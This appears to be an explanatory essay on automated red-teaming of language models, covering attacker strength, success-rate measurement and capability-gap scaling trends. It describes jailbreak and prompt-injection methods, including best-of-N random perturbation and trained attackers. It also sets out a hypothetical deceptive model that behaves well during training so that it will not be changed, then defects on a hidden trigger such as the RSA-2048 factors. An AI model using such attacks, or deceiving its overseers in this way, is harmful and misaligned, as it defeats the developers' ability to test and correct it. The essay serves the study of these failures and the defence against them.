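# Using AI attackers to evaluate AI systems, and how strong the attacker must be

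## Testing an AI system with another AI as the attacker

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. AI developers red-team language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, to see whether someone can make them give dangerous help, leak private data or act against the people they work for. People used to do all of this testing, but developers now give much of it to other AI models, which is called automated red-teaming. The model, program or person that searches for failures is the attacker, and the system under test is the target.

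A campaign that finds failures is easy to interpret because developers can examine the failures. If a campaign finds none, the target may be safe, or the attacker may have been too weak to find the target's flaws. The test log looks much the same in both cases, so a developer can wrongly conclude that the target is safe.

Changing only the attacker can greatly change a test's result, as figures Anthropic published in September 2026 show. They appear in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model. The security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker to plant hostile instructions in coding tasks, making 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, with optional filters off, the attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, which succeeded in 90.93%. The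 Opus 5 figures are slightly harder to interpret because a safety filter passed many of the requests to an older model. But the success rate also rose against Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such rerouting in the first test, from 0.3% to 19.47%. Anthropic considers the newer attacker highly permissive because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the test, an advantage few real attackers would have.

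### Attacker, target and judge

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic loop. An attacker produces an input *x*, the target produces a reply *y*, and a judge computes *r*(*x*, *y*) to decide whether the reply counts as a failure.

A shop's customer-service model might hold a four-digit PIN that staff use to approve refunds, with instructions never to reveal it. Testers give a second language model, the attacker, the goal of getting the PIN. The attacker writes a message as a customer might, and the shop's model, the target, replies. The judge, in this case a few lines of code, checks whether the reply contains the four digits. If it does, the testers have found a failure to fix. Otherwise the attacker tries again, and in better set-ups it reads the refusal first and changes its approach. If a thousand messages don't produce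 the PIN, the shop knows only that this attacker failed in those attempts, and a different attacker might still succeed.

Few real goals can be judged so simply. Deciding whether a reply is offensive, or detailed enough to be dangerous, takes judgement, so testers often use another language model as the judge, and its mistakes directly affect the result.

Most attacks on language models are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider places hostile instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for somebody else. For example, a customer's email might contain hidden text that makes the shop's model send out the PIN. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, also counting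 a chat message that overrides the operator's instructions as a "direct" prompt injection.

Either sort of attack can be static or adaptive. A static attack comes from a fixed list, typically of inputs that worked on some earlier model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the input to the particular target or defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that only adaptive attacks with generous resources give a convincing test, because a developer can usually block any fixed set of inputs without fixing the underlying weakness. Fixed lists also become less useful over time. Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it had retired one prompt-injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

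In practice, the distinction is a matter of degree. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained the attacker on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones, so it had adapted to the tasks but not to the new models.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Testers usually summarise a campaign as an attack success rate. In its most useful form this is the share of test goals on which at least one attack succeeded within a stated number of attempts. The last part of that definition does a lot of work. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

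1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1%, ten attempts give a success rate of about 10%, and 392 attempts give 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes. In that comparison, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an established rival. But they took the best of 392 replies per goal for their method and only one reply for the rival. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to tell which method is stronger.

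Chouldechova and colleagues also tried sending the plain harmful request repeatedly, with no jailbreak. Against one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, 50 repetitions succeeded on 83% of goals under a highly randomised output setting. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the apparent power of some published attacks comes from repeated attempts.

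The formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed in real campaigns. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate for a hundred would be about 99%. The actual rate is probably lower because attackers achieve some goals quickly and others hardly ever, so extra attempts are wasted on the hard ones. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same unevenness in Llama 2. Across most output settings, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20%, while the rate for 49 attempts rose considerably as more goals gained a small but real chance of success. Testers therefore have to measure the many-attempt rate directly, because they cannot calculate it from a one-attempt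 average.

Some reports also use the same name for the share of individual attempts that succeeded. The 2.68% for Opus 5 and the older Gray Swan attacker is a share of attempts. The same campaign broke 27 of the 40 scenarios (68%) at least once. The larger number is the relevant one for a shop worried about its PIN, because a single leak is enough. The smaller number matters more where every failed attempt risks giving the attacker away.

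### What makes an attacker strong

Attack strength is how many of a target's failures an attacker can find. It differs from general capability, which broad benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning measure. The capability gap is the attacker's score on these benchmarks minus the target's. General capability contributes to attack strength, but so do several other factors, and a tester can change most of them without changing the model's benchmark scores.

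- Skill at attacking in particular. A model may be excellent at mathematics and have little idea how to mislead another model, or may refuse to try. Training on attacks can change this, as it apparently did for Gray Swan's newer version.
- Access to the target. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. An attacker may see only the target's outputs, or also the scores that the target assigns to possible outputs, or also its internals, meaning the parameters and the intermediate calculations. Scores tell an attacker when a failed attempt came close. Internals let it compute which changes to an input would help.
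- Knowledge of what has worked before. Attacks often transfer from one model to another, so an attacker with a record of past successes does not start from nothing.
- The number of queries. This covers both how many attempts the attacker gets and whether it sees each reply before making the next.
- Computing power, for training the attacker and for running a longer search.

Developers have some advantages over outside attackers. Perez and colleagues point out that a developer's own team can run as many queries as it can afford, inspect the model and its training data, and start testing before the model is public. But outsiders need only one attack to succeed, and they may try to cause a kind of harm that the developer never thought to test for.

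How strong the attacker should be depends on what the test is for. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with very large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could overcome it in a day. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually do not know the deployment they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. I think these positions reflect different purposes rather than a disagreement about facts. An estimate of likely damage next month needs a realistic attacker, while a claim that a target withstands attack in general needs the strongest one available.

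### From human testers to trained attackers

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to US military simulations in the 1960s meant to anticipate Soviet threats. In a well-known AI case, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within 16 hours, after users had provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft said it had prepared for many types of abuse but had missed this one.

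In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks by human testers from a project at Anthropic that covered models of three sizes. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, but the other types of model did not become harder to attack with size.

Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used one language model to test another. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The attacker was also Gopher, prompted to write questions to ask someone. A much smaller model, which the team had trained to recognise offensive text, judged the replies. Without any training as an attacker, Gopher wrote 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

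The team then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the target's reply was offensive, and the rate of offensive replies rose above 40%. Questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset drew offensive replies about 12% of the time. But 78% of the trained attacker's questions contained the same word, because it had found one weakness and kept exploiting it. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model's language restored much of the variety but lowered the success rate. An attacker can therefore have a high success rate while searching narrowly, so a developer who wants to find all of a target's flaws needs variety as well.

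The paper also reports results for a smaller attacker, which bear more directly on how capable the attacker must be. An untrained attacker with 7 billion parameters instead of 280 billion drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time, slightly more often than the large one, and its questions were more varied. This is suggestive but limited evidence. Only a written prompt restrained the target, which had no training to refuse, so its failures were easy to trigger. The team also did not repeat the reinforcement learning with the small model.

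In 2025 and 2026, researchers were training attackers against much tougher targets. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune an attacker to each defence, and Gray Swan built the attack tool used in Anthropic's coding tests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and defenders train against each other.

Testing has moved from people to AI attackers mainly because of scale. Perez and colleagues called human testing "effective but expensive", and the expense has grown since. Anthropic's September coding comparison covered six model settings, each with and without extra filters. At 8,000 attempts for each of these twelve combinations, testing one attacker on one type of task takes 96,000 attempts, and much of the work must be repeated for the next release. Hiring people to do this would cost too much. However, Nasr and colleagues still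 rated human testers the most effective source of tailored attacks in 2025.

### How strong is strong enough?

The attacker may need to match the target in general ability. A less capable model may not think of a deception that would work on a more capable one, or may not understand what the target is doing well enough to exploit it. Perez and colleagues saw a further advantage in using the target itself as the attacker, because they expected a model's problems to overlap with the problems it can find. In one of their tests, the attacker asked about an entity whose email address the target had memorised. If the attacker does need to match the target, success rates should fall as the target becomes more capable than the attacker, and more queries should not make up the difference. The most capable model in existence would also be hard to test, because its only equal would be a copy of itself.

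A rival view is that a weaker attacker is enough if it is specialised or well resourced. Finding a flaw may be much easier than building a system without one, and training, access or many attempts may make up for a lack of general ability. The 7-billion-parameter attacker fits this view, though its target was easy. If this view is right, developers can keep testing new models with older or smaller ones, provided they put enough resources into the attack.

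An attacker's failure to find anything does not prove a target safe. There are far too many possible inputs to search, and a clean result covers only the kinds the attacker tended to try. Perez and colleagues wrote that if no test case produces harmful behaviour, there is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". The value of a clean result therefore depends on how closely that distribution resembles what a better attacker would try.

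## What theory says about weak attackers

Developers can keep testing new models with older or smaller ones only if a weak attacker's score stays roughly accurate. Researchers worked out much of the theory using image classifiers, programs that label pictures. By 2018 many groups had published defences against adversarial examples, pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them, and reported that standard attacks no longer worked. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) asked whether the defences had removed the adversarial examples or had only made them harder for those attacks to find.

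### True risk, measured risk and obscurity

An ordinary test of a classifier measures average performance. Testers draw a few hundred examples, count the mistakes and get a fair estimate, which may be slightly high or low. But a system with an excellent average can still fail badly on rare inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A test on a million random cases has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who searches for one may find it. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini made a similar point about chatbots, which look well behaved on ordinary requests even though developers need them to behave well in the worst case.

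Uesato and colleagues therefore work with adversarial risk, the average loss when somebody picks the worst allowed input for every task:

*L*(*θ*) = average over tasks (*x*, *y*) of [ the largest ℓ(*m*(*x*′), *y*) for any *x*′ in *N*(*x*) ]

- *x* is the ordinary input for a task and *y* is the correct answer.
- *m* is the target, and *θ* stands for its parameters.
- *N*(*x*) is the set of inputs that the attacker may use in place of *x*. For pictures, it usually contains every image that differs from the original by no more than a small fixed amount.
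- *x*′ is one of those allowed inputs.
- ℓ is the loss, a number that measures how bad the target's answer is.

The definition also applies to the shop's customer-service model and its secret PIN. Each task is a conversation, *N*(*x*) contains every message a customer could send, and the loss is 1 if the reply reveals the PIN and 0 if it doesn't. With this 0-or-1 loss, *L* is the share of tasks on which at least one allowed input makes the target fail.

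Testers can rarely calculate *L*. As Carlini and colleagues note, trying every allowed input would work in principle but usually takes far too long. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^80 possible messages of just twenty words. So testers choose an attacker, *f*, and measure the loss that it achieves:

*L̂*(*θ*, *f*) = average over tasks (*x*, *y*) of ℓ(*m*(*f*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)), *y*)

Here *f*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) is the input that the attacker comes up with after looking at the target's parameters and the task. Uesato and colleagues call *L̂* the surrogate risk, because it stands in for the quantity that testers want to know. When the loss is 1 or 0, it is the attack success rate. The difference between the two risks is the target's obscurity to that attacker:

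Obscurity(*θ*, *f*) = *L*(*θ*) − *L̂*(*θ*, *f*)

Obscurity is high when many inputs would make the target fail and the attacker misses most of them.

The surrogate risk *L̂* is a lower bound on the true risk *L*. On each task the attacker submits an input from *N*(*x*), and the loss on that input is at most the largest loss in the set, so the same holds for the average over tasks. An attacker that always finds the worst input gives *L̂* = *L*. A weak attacker's mistakes can only make the target look safer than it is. Testing on more tasks will not correct this, because it only makes the estimate of *L̂* more precise.

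The argument assumes that the judge is right, since a judge that counts harmless replies as failures can push the reported figure above the true one. It also assumes that the sample of tasks is large enough, since a small sample can give too high a figure by chance, and that testers allow the same number of attempts in both definitions.

*L* may itself be too low. Uesato and colleagues point out that it covers only the inputs in *N*(*x*), so it is a lower bound on the worst loss over all possible inputs. If the shop's testers define *N*(*x*) as typed messages but customers can also send photographs, even a perfect attacker will miss any failures that only photographs can cause.

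Researchers need a proof to put an upper bound on the risk. Uesato and colleagues describe work on certificates, in which researchers replace the search for the worst input with an easier mathematical problem whose exact solution is at least as bad as the true worst case. If the target passes even in that case, no allowed input can make it fail. But a proof needs a mathematical definition of failure, which is hard to write for "gives dangerous help".

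### An invented test with two attackers

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 tasks, and the worst allowed inputs would defeat it on 400 of them. The true risk is 40%, unknown to the developer. Attacker A finds failures on 30 tasks, giving an estimated risk of 3%. Attacker B finds failures on 250, giving an estimate of 25%. The target's obscurity, the gap between the true risk and the estimate, is 37 percentage points for A and 15 for B.

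A developer who has only A's report sees a model that holds up 97% of the time. With both reports, the developer can tell that the true risk is at least 25% and that A missed at least 22 points of it. Neither obscurity nor the true risk can be calculated, but a stronger attacker always gives a minimum for how much a weaker one missed. The weaker attacker's results can also raise the minimum for the true risk. If none of A's 30 failures are among B's 250, the two reports together prove a risk of at least 28%.

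Now suppose the developer trains the model against A by collecting the 30 successful inputs and teaching the model to refuse them. The model may learn only to recognise A's style of attack, so that a different wording still works on the same tasks, or it may learn something general about what it should refuse.

| | True risk | A reports | B reports | Obscurity to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 3% | 25% | 37 points |
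| After training, narrow lesson | 40% | 0% | 25% | 40 points |
| After training, general lesson | 10% | 0% | 6% | 10 points |

Testing with A gives 0% in both cases, so a developer who retests with A alone cannot tell a useless fix from a good one. In the narrow case, the reported figure improves but the model is as unsafe as before. Uesato and colleagues describe this as optimising the surrogate instead of the true risk.

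Something similar happens in real image classifiers. Many attacks on them use the gradient, which is calculated from the target's internals and shows which small changes to the picture would raise the loss fastest. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained a classifier against an attacker that took a single step along the gradient. The classifier developed gradients that misled such an attacker, although harmful pictures still existed. Uesato and colleagues considered training against a strong attacker that took many steps to be one of the few methods that seemed to lower the true risk. They also broke several other published defences with better attacks.

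When an attacker finds no bad inputs, it is very hard to tell whether the target has any, but testers can often reason instead about whether that attacker would have found them if they existed. One check is to imagine giving the attacker an unlimited budget. An attack that keeps improving its input against the target itself may eventually approach the worst case. An attack prepared on a different model may never do so, because the two models can have different weaknesses. A bigger budget therefore makes up for weakness in only some attackers.

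### Why a weaker attacker might be enough

Under these definitions, the result depends only on the inputs the attacker finds, and general capability is not a requirement. The definitions therefore allow for an attacker much less capable than the target, and there are three main reasons to expect that such an attacker could work.

An attacker needs to find only one input that the target handles badly, and being more capable may not protect the target much. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) points out that even AlphaZero, which plays board games far better than any person, is highly vulnerable to attack. The paper raises the possibility that worst-case performance will keep lagging behind average performance as systems improve. Carlini and colleagues likewise describe classifiers that beat people on ordinary pictures but do no better than random guessing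 under attack.

This argument is sound if the goal is to refute a claim of safety, because a single failure refutes the claim even if a weak attacker found it. But a developer usually wants to find and fix everything that a future attacker might exploit, so its testers, like defenders, have to cover all the inputs. If they find 999 of a thousand holes, an outsider can still succeed by finding the one they missed. The attacker's advantage also shrinks as the target improves, because the easy failures disappear first.

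It may also be much easier to recognise a failure than to avoid all of them. The shop's judge, for example, only has to look for four digits. When the check is this easy and reliable, an attacker can generate huge numbers of inputs and keep the ones that succeed, without understanding why they work. This works well when failures are common. When they are rare, the attacker also needs some indication that it is getting closer, which a yes-or-no check doesn't provide. Somebody guessing a long password can check each guess instantly and still never find it. Some failures are also hard to recognise. If the target writes a long program with a subtle flaw, the judge may need nearly as much skill as the target had.

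The attacker may also have access or time that the target lacks. A developer's attacker can spend weeks preparing one message with full knowledge of the target's internals, while the target has to answer each message as it comes. Carlini and colleagues recommend giving the attacker complete knowledge of how a defence works, since a defence that survives this should also survive attackers who know less. A defence tested only against less informed attackers may not survive a fully informed one.

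How much that access helps depends on whether the attacker can use it. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any of the inputs that cause failures, for instance by adding a step that gradients cannot pass through. The attacker then has to try small changes and watch the output, which Uesato and colleagues found to be orders of magnitude less efficient. A slow target makes this worse, since each trial takes longer. They treat this slowness as a form of obscurity too, because an attacker with more resources might find failures that the testers lacked the resources to look for. The attacker's advantage in time is also smaller when the target can reason for a long time or has a separate model checking its replies.

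So a weaker attacker can be enough where failures are fairly common or the search gets useful feedback, provided that somebody can recognise the failures. Capability helps to meet these conditions, but there are other ways to meet them. This assumes that the attacker could produce the bad inputs if it knew where to look.

### Failures that no tester can trigger

A target might fail only in situations that the attacker cannot construct. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019), a forum post based on research at OpenAI, describes this case and credits its central example to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The concern is a deceptive model that behaves well during training so that the developer will not change it, but would behave differently once in use. Such a model would look for a reliable sign that training was over.

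In Christiano's example, the sign is the pair of large primes whose product is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Multiplying two primes is easy, but when Hubinger wrote, no known method could factor a number that large in a reasonable time. The model in the example checks whether its input contains these primes. If it does, the model does something terrible, and otherwise it behaves perfectly. An attacker who can't factor the number will never see the bad behaviour. After release, somebody may publish the factors, and the model may read them.

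This target has the highest possible obscurity, as Uesato and colleagues use the term. Any task can include a message containing the factors, so the true risk is 100%, but every attacker that cannot factor the number reports 0%. Even an attacker far more capable than the target could do no better, because it has to factor the number while the target only has to multiply. Easy checking helped the weak attacker earlier, but here it helps the target. An attacker that read the whole rule in the target's internals could identify the flaw exactly and still be unable to write the message that proves it.

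Which numbers are too hard to factor changes over time. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring a smaller, 270-digit number from the same challenge on 19 September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. According to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026), the German agency was reviewing a claim on 30 November that RSA-2048 had been cracked, and no AI lab had confirmed it. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that AI labs had confirmed key encryption flaws and were working with the US government to address them.

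The argument still holds if someone factors RSA-2048, since a model could use a longer number or another kind of puzzle. But a clean test result can go out of date, because a developer with the factors could test for this trigger today, and a test from before anyone had them would have missed it.

Hubinger extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. A model trained on a lot of web text might behave well until it sees signs of a year later than any in its training data. A tester can easily type a false date, but inventing convincing news and web pages to match is harder. The model might even behave well until it sees the solution to a puzzle that nobody knows to be solvable. The attacker then cannot show that the bad behaviour will ever happen, let alone trigger it.

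It is much less clear how likely any of this is. The factoring example is deliberately artificial, and it shows that testing can fail completely, not that ordinary training produces such models. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a flaw that no efficient test of the model's behaviour will reveal. The proof does not establish whether a model could acquire a hidden trigger without anyone planting it.

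Random failures are easier to deal with than triggered ones. Hubinger calculates that after *n* clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in *m* later uses is *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1), assuming every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand. The formula also assumes that testing and later use look the same to the target, which is false for a model that fails only when triggered.

### Letting the attacker describe a situation

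Christiano proposes making the attacker's job easier. In ordinary adversarial training, a developer has an attacker find inputs that make the target misbehave, then penalises the target for that misbehaviour. In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker only has to describe such an input. Hubinger calls this description a pseudo-input. For example, the attacker might write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer would judge what the target would do if given such an input. Neither the attacker nor the overseer needs to know the factors.

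The aim is only to rule out unacceptable behaviour, so an honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. Christiano adds two conditions. It must be easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input (a description of a possible input), and easy for the attacker to find a pseudo-input that exposes a bad model. The first condition excludes descriptions such as "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", which no model could pass because they describe a failure by definition.

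Hubinger would allow such descriptions and weight each by how likely it is to come true. If the attacker offers the description *α*, the target's penalty is

P(an input in real use fits *α*) × P(the target behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits *α*).

Suppose the overseer thinks that one input in a thousand will contain the factors, and that the target is certain to misbehave when it sees them. The penalty is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The description "a customer asks about a refund" might fit 90% of inputs, but the target always behaves well on them, so the penalty is 0.9 × 0 = 0. The attacker looks for the highest penalty, so it would choose the description with the factors, and training would push the target to drop its trigger.

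This penalty is again a lower bound, even if the overseer's estimates are perfect. The product is the probability that an input fits the description and the target misbehaves on it, so it leaves out misbehaviour on inputs that don't fit. If the attacker thinks of the wrong description, the target still looks safer than it is. The penalty can also be tiny. One input in a thousand was a generous guess, and if the true figure is one in ten billion, ordinary errors in the overseer's estimates will be much larger than the penalty.

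Hubinger concedes that the proposal only shifts much of the difficulty to the overseer. The attacker could submit "any input on which this model behaves unacceptably", which covers every failure but gives the overseer no information. The overseer would then have to do all the work of estimating how the target would behave on inputs that it can never show to the target. That requires transparency tools, which reveal what the target knows and what its decisions depend on. Hubinger thinks the proposal mostly works if good enough tools exist and otherwise has little chance.

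The overseer also has to be trustworthy. In Hubinger's scheme it is an "amplified" version of the target, such as a person who can consult the model being tested, which should give the overseer access to the target's knowledge. But if the target is deceptive, the model the person consults may be deceptive too. Hubinger suggests having the person consult an earlier version that the developer still trusts, and checking often enough that the target has no time to learn to fool the overseer. If a check finds a problem, the developer searches back through the saved versions for the point where it began and retrains from just before it.

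Some bad behaviour may have no trigger for an attacker to find. Hubinger describes a model that behaves well only because it has not yet thought hard enough or learned enough to see that deception would benefit it. The overseer would have to predict what the model will conclude later, in situations neither has encountered.

Training on the overseer's estimates also brings back the problem with attacker A. If the overseer has a blind spot, training can lower the target's penalty by moving its failures into that blind spot.

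A related method lets the attacker change the target's internal calculations directly, so that the target acts as if it had seen the factors. This avoids the puzzle, but the attacker's power then needs a limit, because an attacker with enough freedom to rewrite the calculations can make any model misbehave, even a harmless one. A good model may also contain parts that predict what a hostile person would do, and an attacker could use these to produce hostile behaviour that the model would never have shown otherwise. But if the limit is too tight, the attacker may miss a trigger that is spread across the network in a form nobody recognises.

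Hubinger expects it to be easier to raise suspicion about a bad model than to clear a good one. An overseer should be uncertain by default, so an attacker only has to point to a plausible way the target could fail. A good model has to convince the overseer that no such failure exists, while staying useful enough to compete with models that don't face this demand. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition.

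For this kind of failure, the attacker's score on general benchmarks is the wrong measure of whether it is strong enough. Hubinger requires the overseer to know more about the target's internals than the target does. The post does not explain the mechanism by which an overseer could reach that point, and it leaves open whether the necessary tools would keep working as models grow.

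## Experiments that vary the attacker's capability and budget

Hidden triggers are an extreme case. In ordinary jailbreaks, where the attacker can feasibly find inputs that defeat the target, the attacker's general ability predicts its success fairly well. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 22 attacker models against 29 targets, more than 600 pairs.

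### Success and the capability gap

The attackers followed four published jailbreak procedures that imitate how human testers work. Each attacker tried to make each target comply with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and had up to 25 attempts at each request. The researchers measured general ability by the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

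More capable models were better attackers, and their success rate rose roughly linearly with their MMLU-Pro score. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success was especially correlated with scores on the social science questions. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are, since those abilities may help an attacker more than knowledge of chemistry or code.

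From these results they derived a curve that predicts the success rate from the capability gap:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*

The logit of a proportion *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. It stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the logit, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. *k* measures how steeply success changes with the gap, and *b* sets the success rate when the two models have equal scores. The median values are *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

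Take an attacker that scores 0.62 and a target that scores 0.85. Their logits are 0.49 and 1.73, so the gap is about −1.25. Multiplying by *k* gives −2.15, adding *b* gives −2.94, and a logit of −2.94 is a success rate of 5%. The same steps give the other rows here:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.85 | −1.25 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.35 | 20% |
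| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.46 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 0.62 | +1.25 | 80% |

A developer who tested the 0.85 model with the weakest of these attackers would see 95% of the requests fail, but the 0.90 attacker would succeed with half of them. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, the target's obscurity to the weak attacker is at least 45 percentage points.

The attacker's success rate rises gradually around the point where its score equals the target's. An attacker slightly behind its target succeeds on a fifth of the requests, and an equal one succeeds on less than a third. Requiring the attacker to match the target is therefore too crude a rule. A matching attacker gives a better estimate of the true risk than a weaker one, but the estimate comes close only when the attacker is well ahead.

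### What the curve leaves out

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) covered more than 500 pairs. The 2026 revision added more pairs and changed "laws" in the title to "trends". The softer word seems right because the fit has some clear exceptions and rests on a correlation.

Early models in Meta's Llama family are outliers. The curve accounts for a target only through its exam score, and training a model to refuse can change its resistance a lot without changing that score. Such training may also explain part of the main result, the fall in attack success against more capable targets, because newer targets tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training.

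A better way to separate the two is to hold the model's size and the attacker fixed and vary only the training. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) did this with four 8-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 3, an open model, each released at a different stage of training. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that rewrote its request after each refusal, with a budget of ten queries. It succeeded on every request against the version with no training as an assistant, and on 42% against the version trained on example answers. The rate then rose to 75% after training on people's preferences between answers and 79% after reinforcement learning. Later stages usually raise a model's benchmark scores or leave them unchanged, so a curve based on capability would have predicted a fall.

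In the same paper, the robustness of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is even harder to summarize in a single number. Safety training cut the rewriting attacker's success rate from 98% to 75%, but the success rate of an attack that used the target's gradients rose from 36% to 67%.

The target mattered most in another comparison. In *ACEA*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) had an attacker try to extract invented secrets from a target chatbot protected by a filter. They ran one attacker for thirty rounds against each combination of filter and target. With the weakest filter, the attacker succeeded in none of the rounds against one target and in 70% against another. Replacing the model inside the better filter with one about forty times smaller made almost no difference.

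Shen and colleagues attribute the difference between targets to the targets' alignment, but their data can't separate alignment from capability. The target that failed 70% of the time was a 3-billion-parameter Mistral model, the smallest of the four, and the one that never failed was probably Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Panfilov and colleagues' curve would predict the same ordering. Most of the figures also come from single runs, and three runs of one pairing gave 20%, 0% and 20%. Because the attacker never changed, the experiment is evidence that a success rate means little without the name of the target, but it doesn't show how capable the attacker must be.

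General ability is also an imperfect guide to how well a model attacks. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), four models attacked nine targets in ten-turn conversations, and their success varied widely. Qwen3 235B, a large model, mostly failed, often because it listed the questions it planned to ask or explained its strategy, which let the target recognise the attempt.

 

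A stronger attack procedure raises *b*, which increases the success rate at every capability gap. If *b* rose from −0.79 to 1, for example, an attacker as capable as its target would succeed 73% of the time, and the 0.62 attacker's success rate against the 0.85 target would rise from 5% to 24%. Specialised training can also raise a single attacker's success rate. The published numbers therefore describe general-purpose models using 2025 methods, and a developer who used them to choose an attacker would need to measure them again for each new method.

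### The forecast for human testers

If success depends on the gap between attacker and target, an attacker of fixed ability will do worse as targets become more capable. Panfilov and colleagues apply this to human testers by assigning them a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. With the median values, the curve predicts that the testers succeed on 49% of requests against a target that scores 0.85, 11% at 0.95 and 2% at 0.98.

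The direction of this forecast is more believable than its numbers. The drop from 11% to 2% comes from three more correct answers per hundred, and a handful of faulty questions in the benchmark could shift a score by that much. An exam score is also an odd measure of a human tester. People learn from each other's successes, work in teams and use AI models as tools, so their ability to attack can change while their exam score stays the same.

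One recent comparison fits the general idea but shows no sign of the collapse in human testers' effectiveness that the curve predicts. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, a set of prompt-injection tasks that human testers had also attempted. Without access to the target, the model did about as well as the human testers on average. A general-purpose model had therefore roughly caught up with human testers on this kind of task by mid-2026, whereas Nasr and colleagues had still ranked people first in 2025.

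### What more attempts buy

Panfilov and colleagues stopped at 25 attempts per request. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, allowed up to 10,000, using an attack that needs almost no intelligence. A program makes random changes to a refused request and sends each version until one works. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the models of 2024, at least, a large enough budget could therefore replace nearly all of the attacker's ability.

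Hughes and colleagues found that success grew with the number of attempts, roughly following a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts has a similar proportional effect. If such a law were dependable, developers could test with few attempts and calculate how often an attacker who made many more would succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimated how the chance of success varies between requests, then used 100 samples to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

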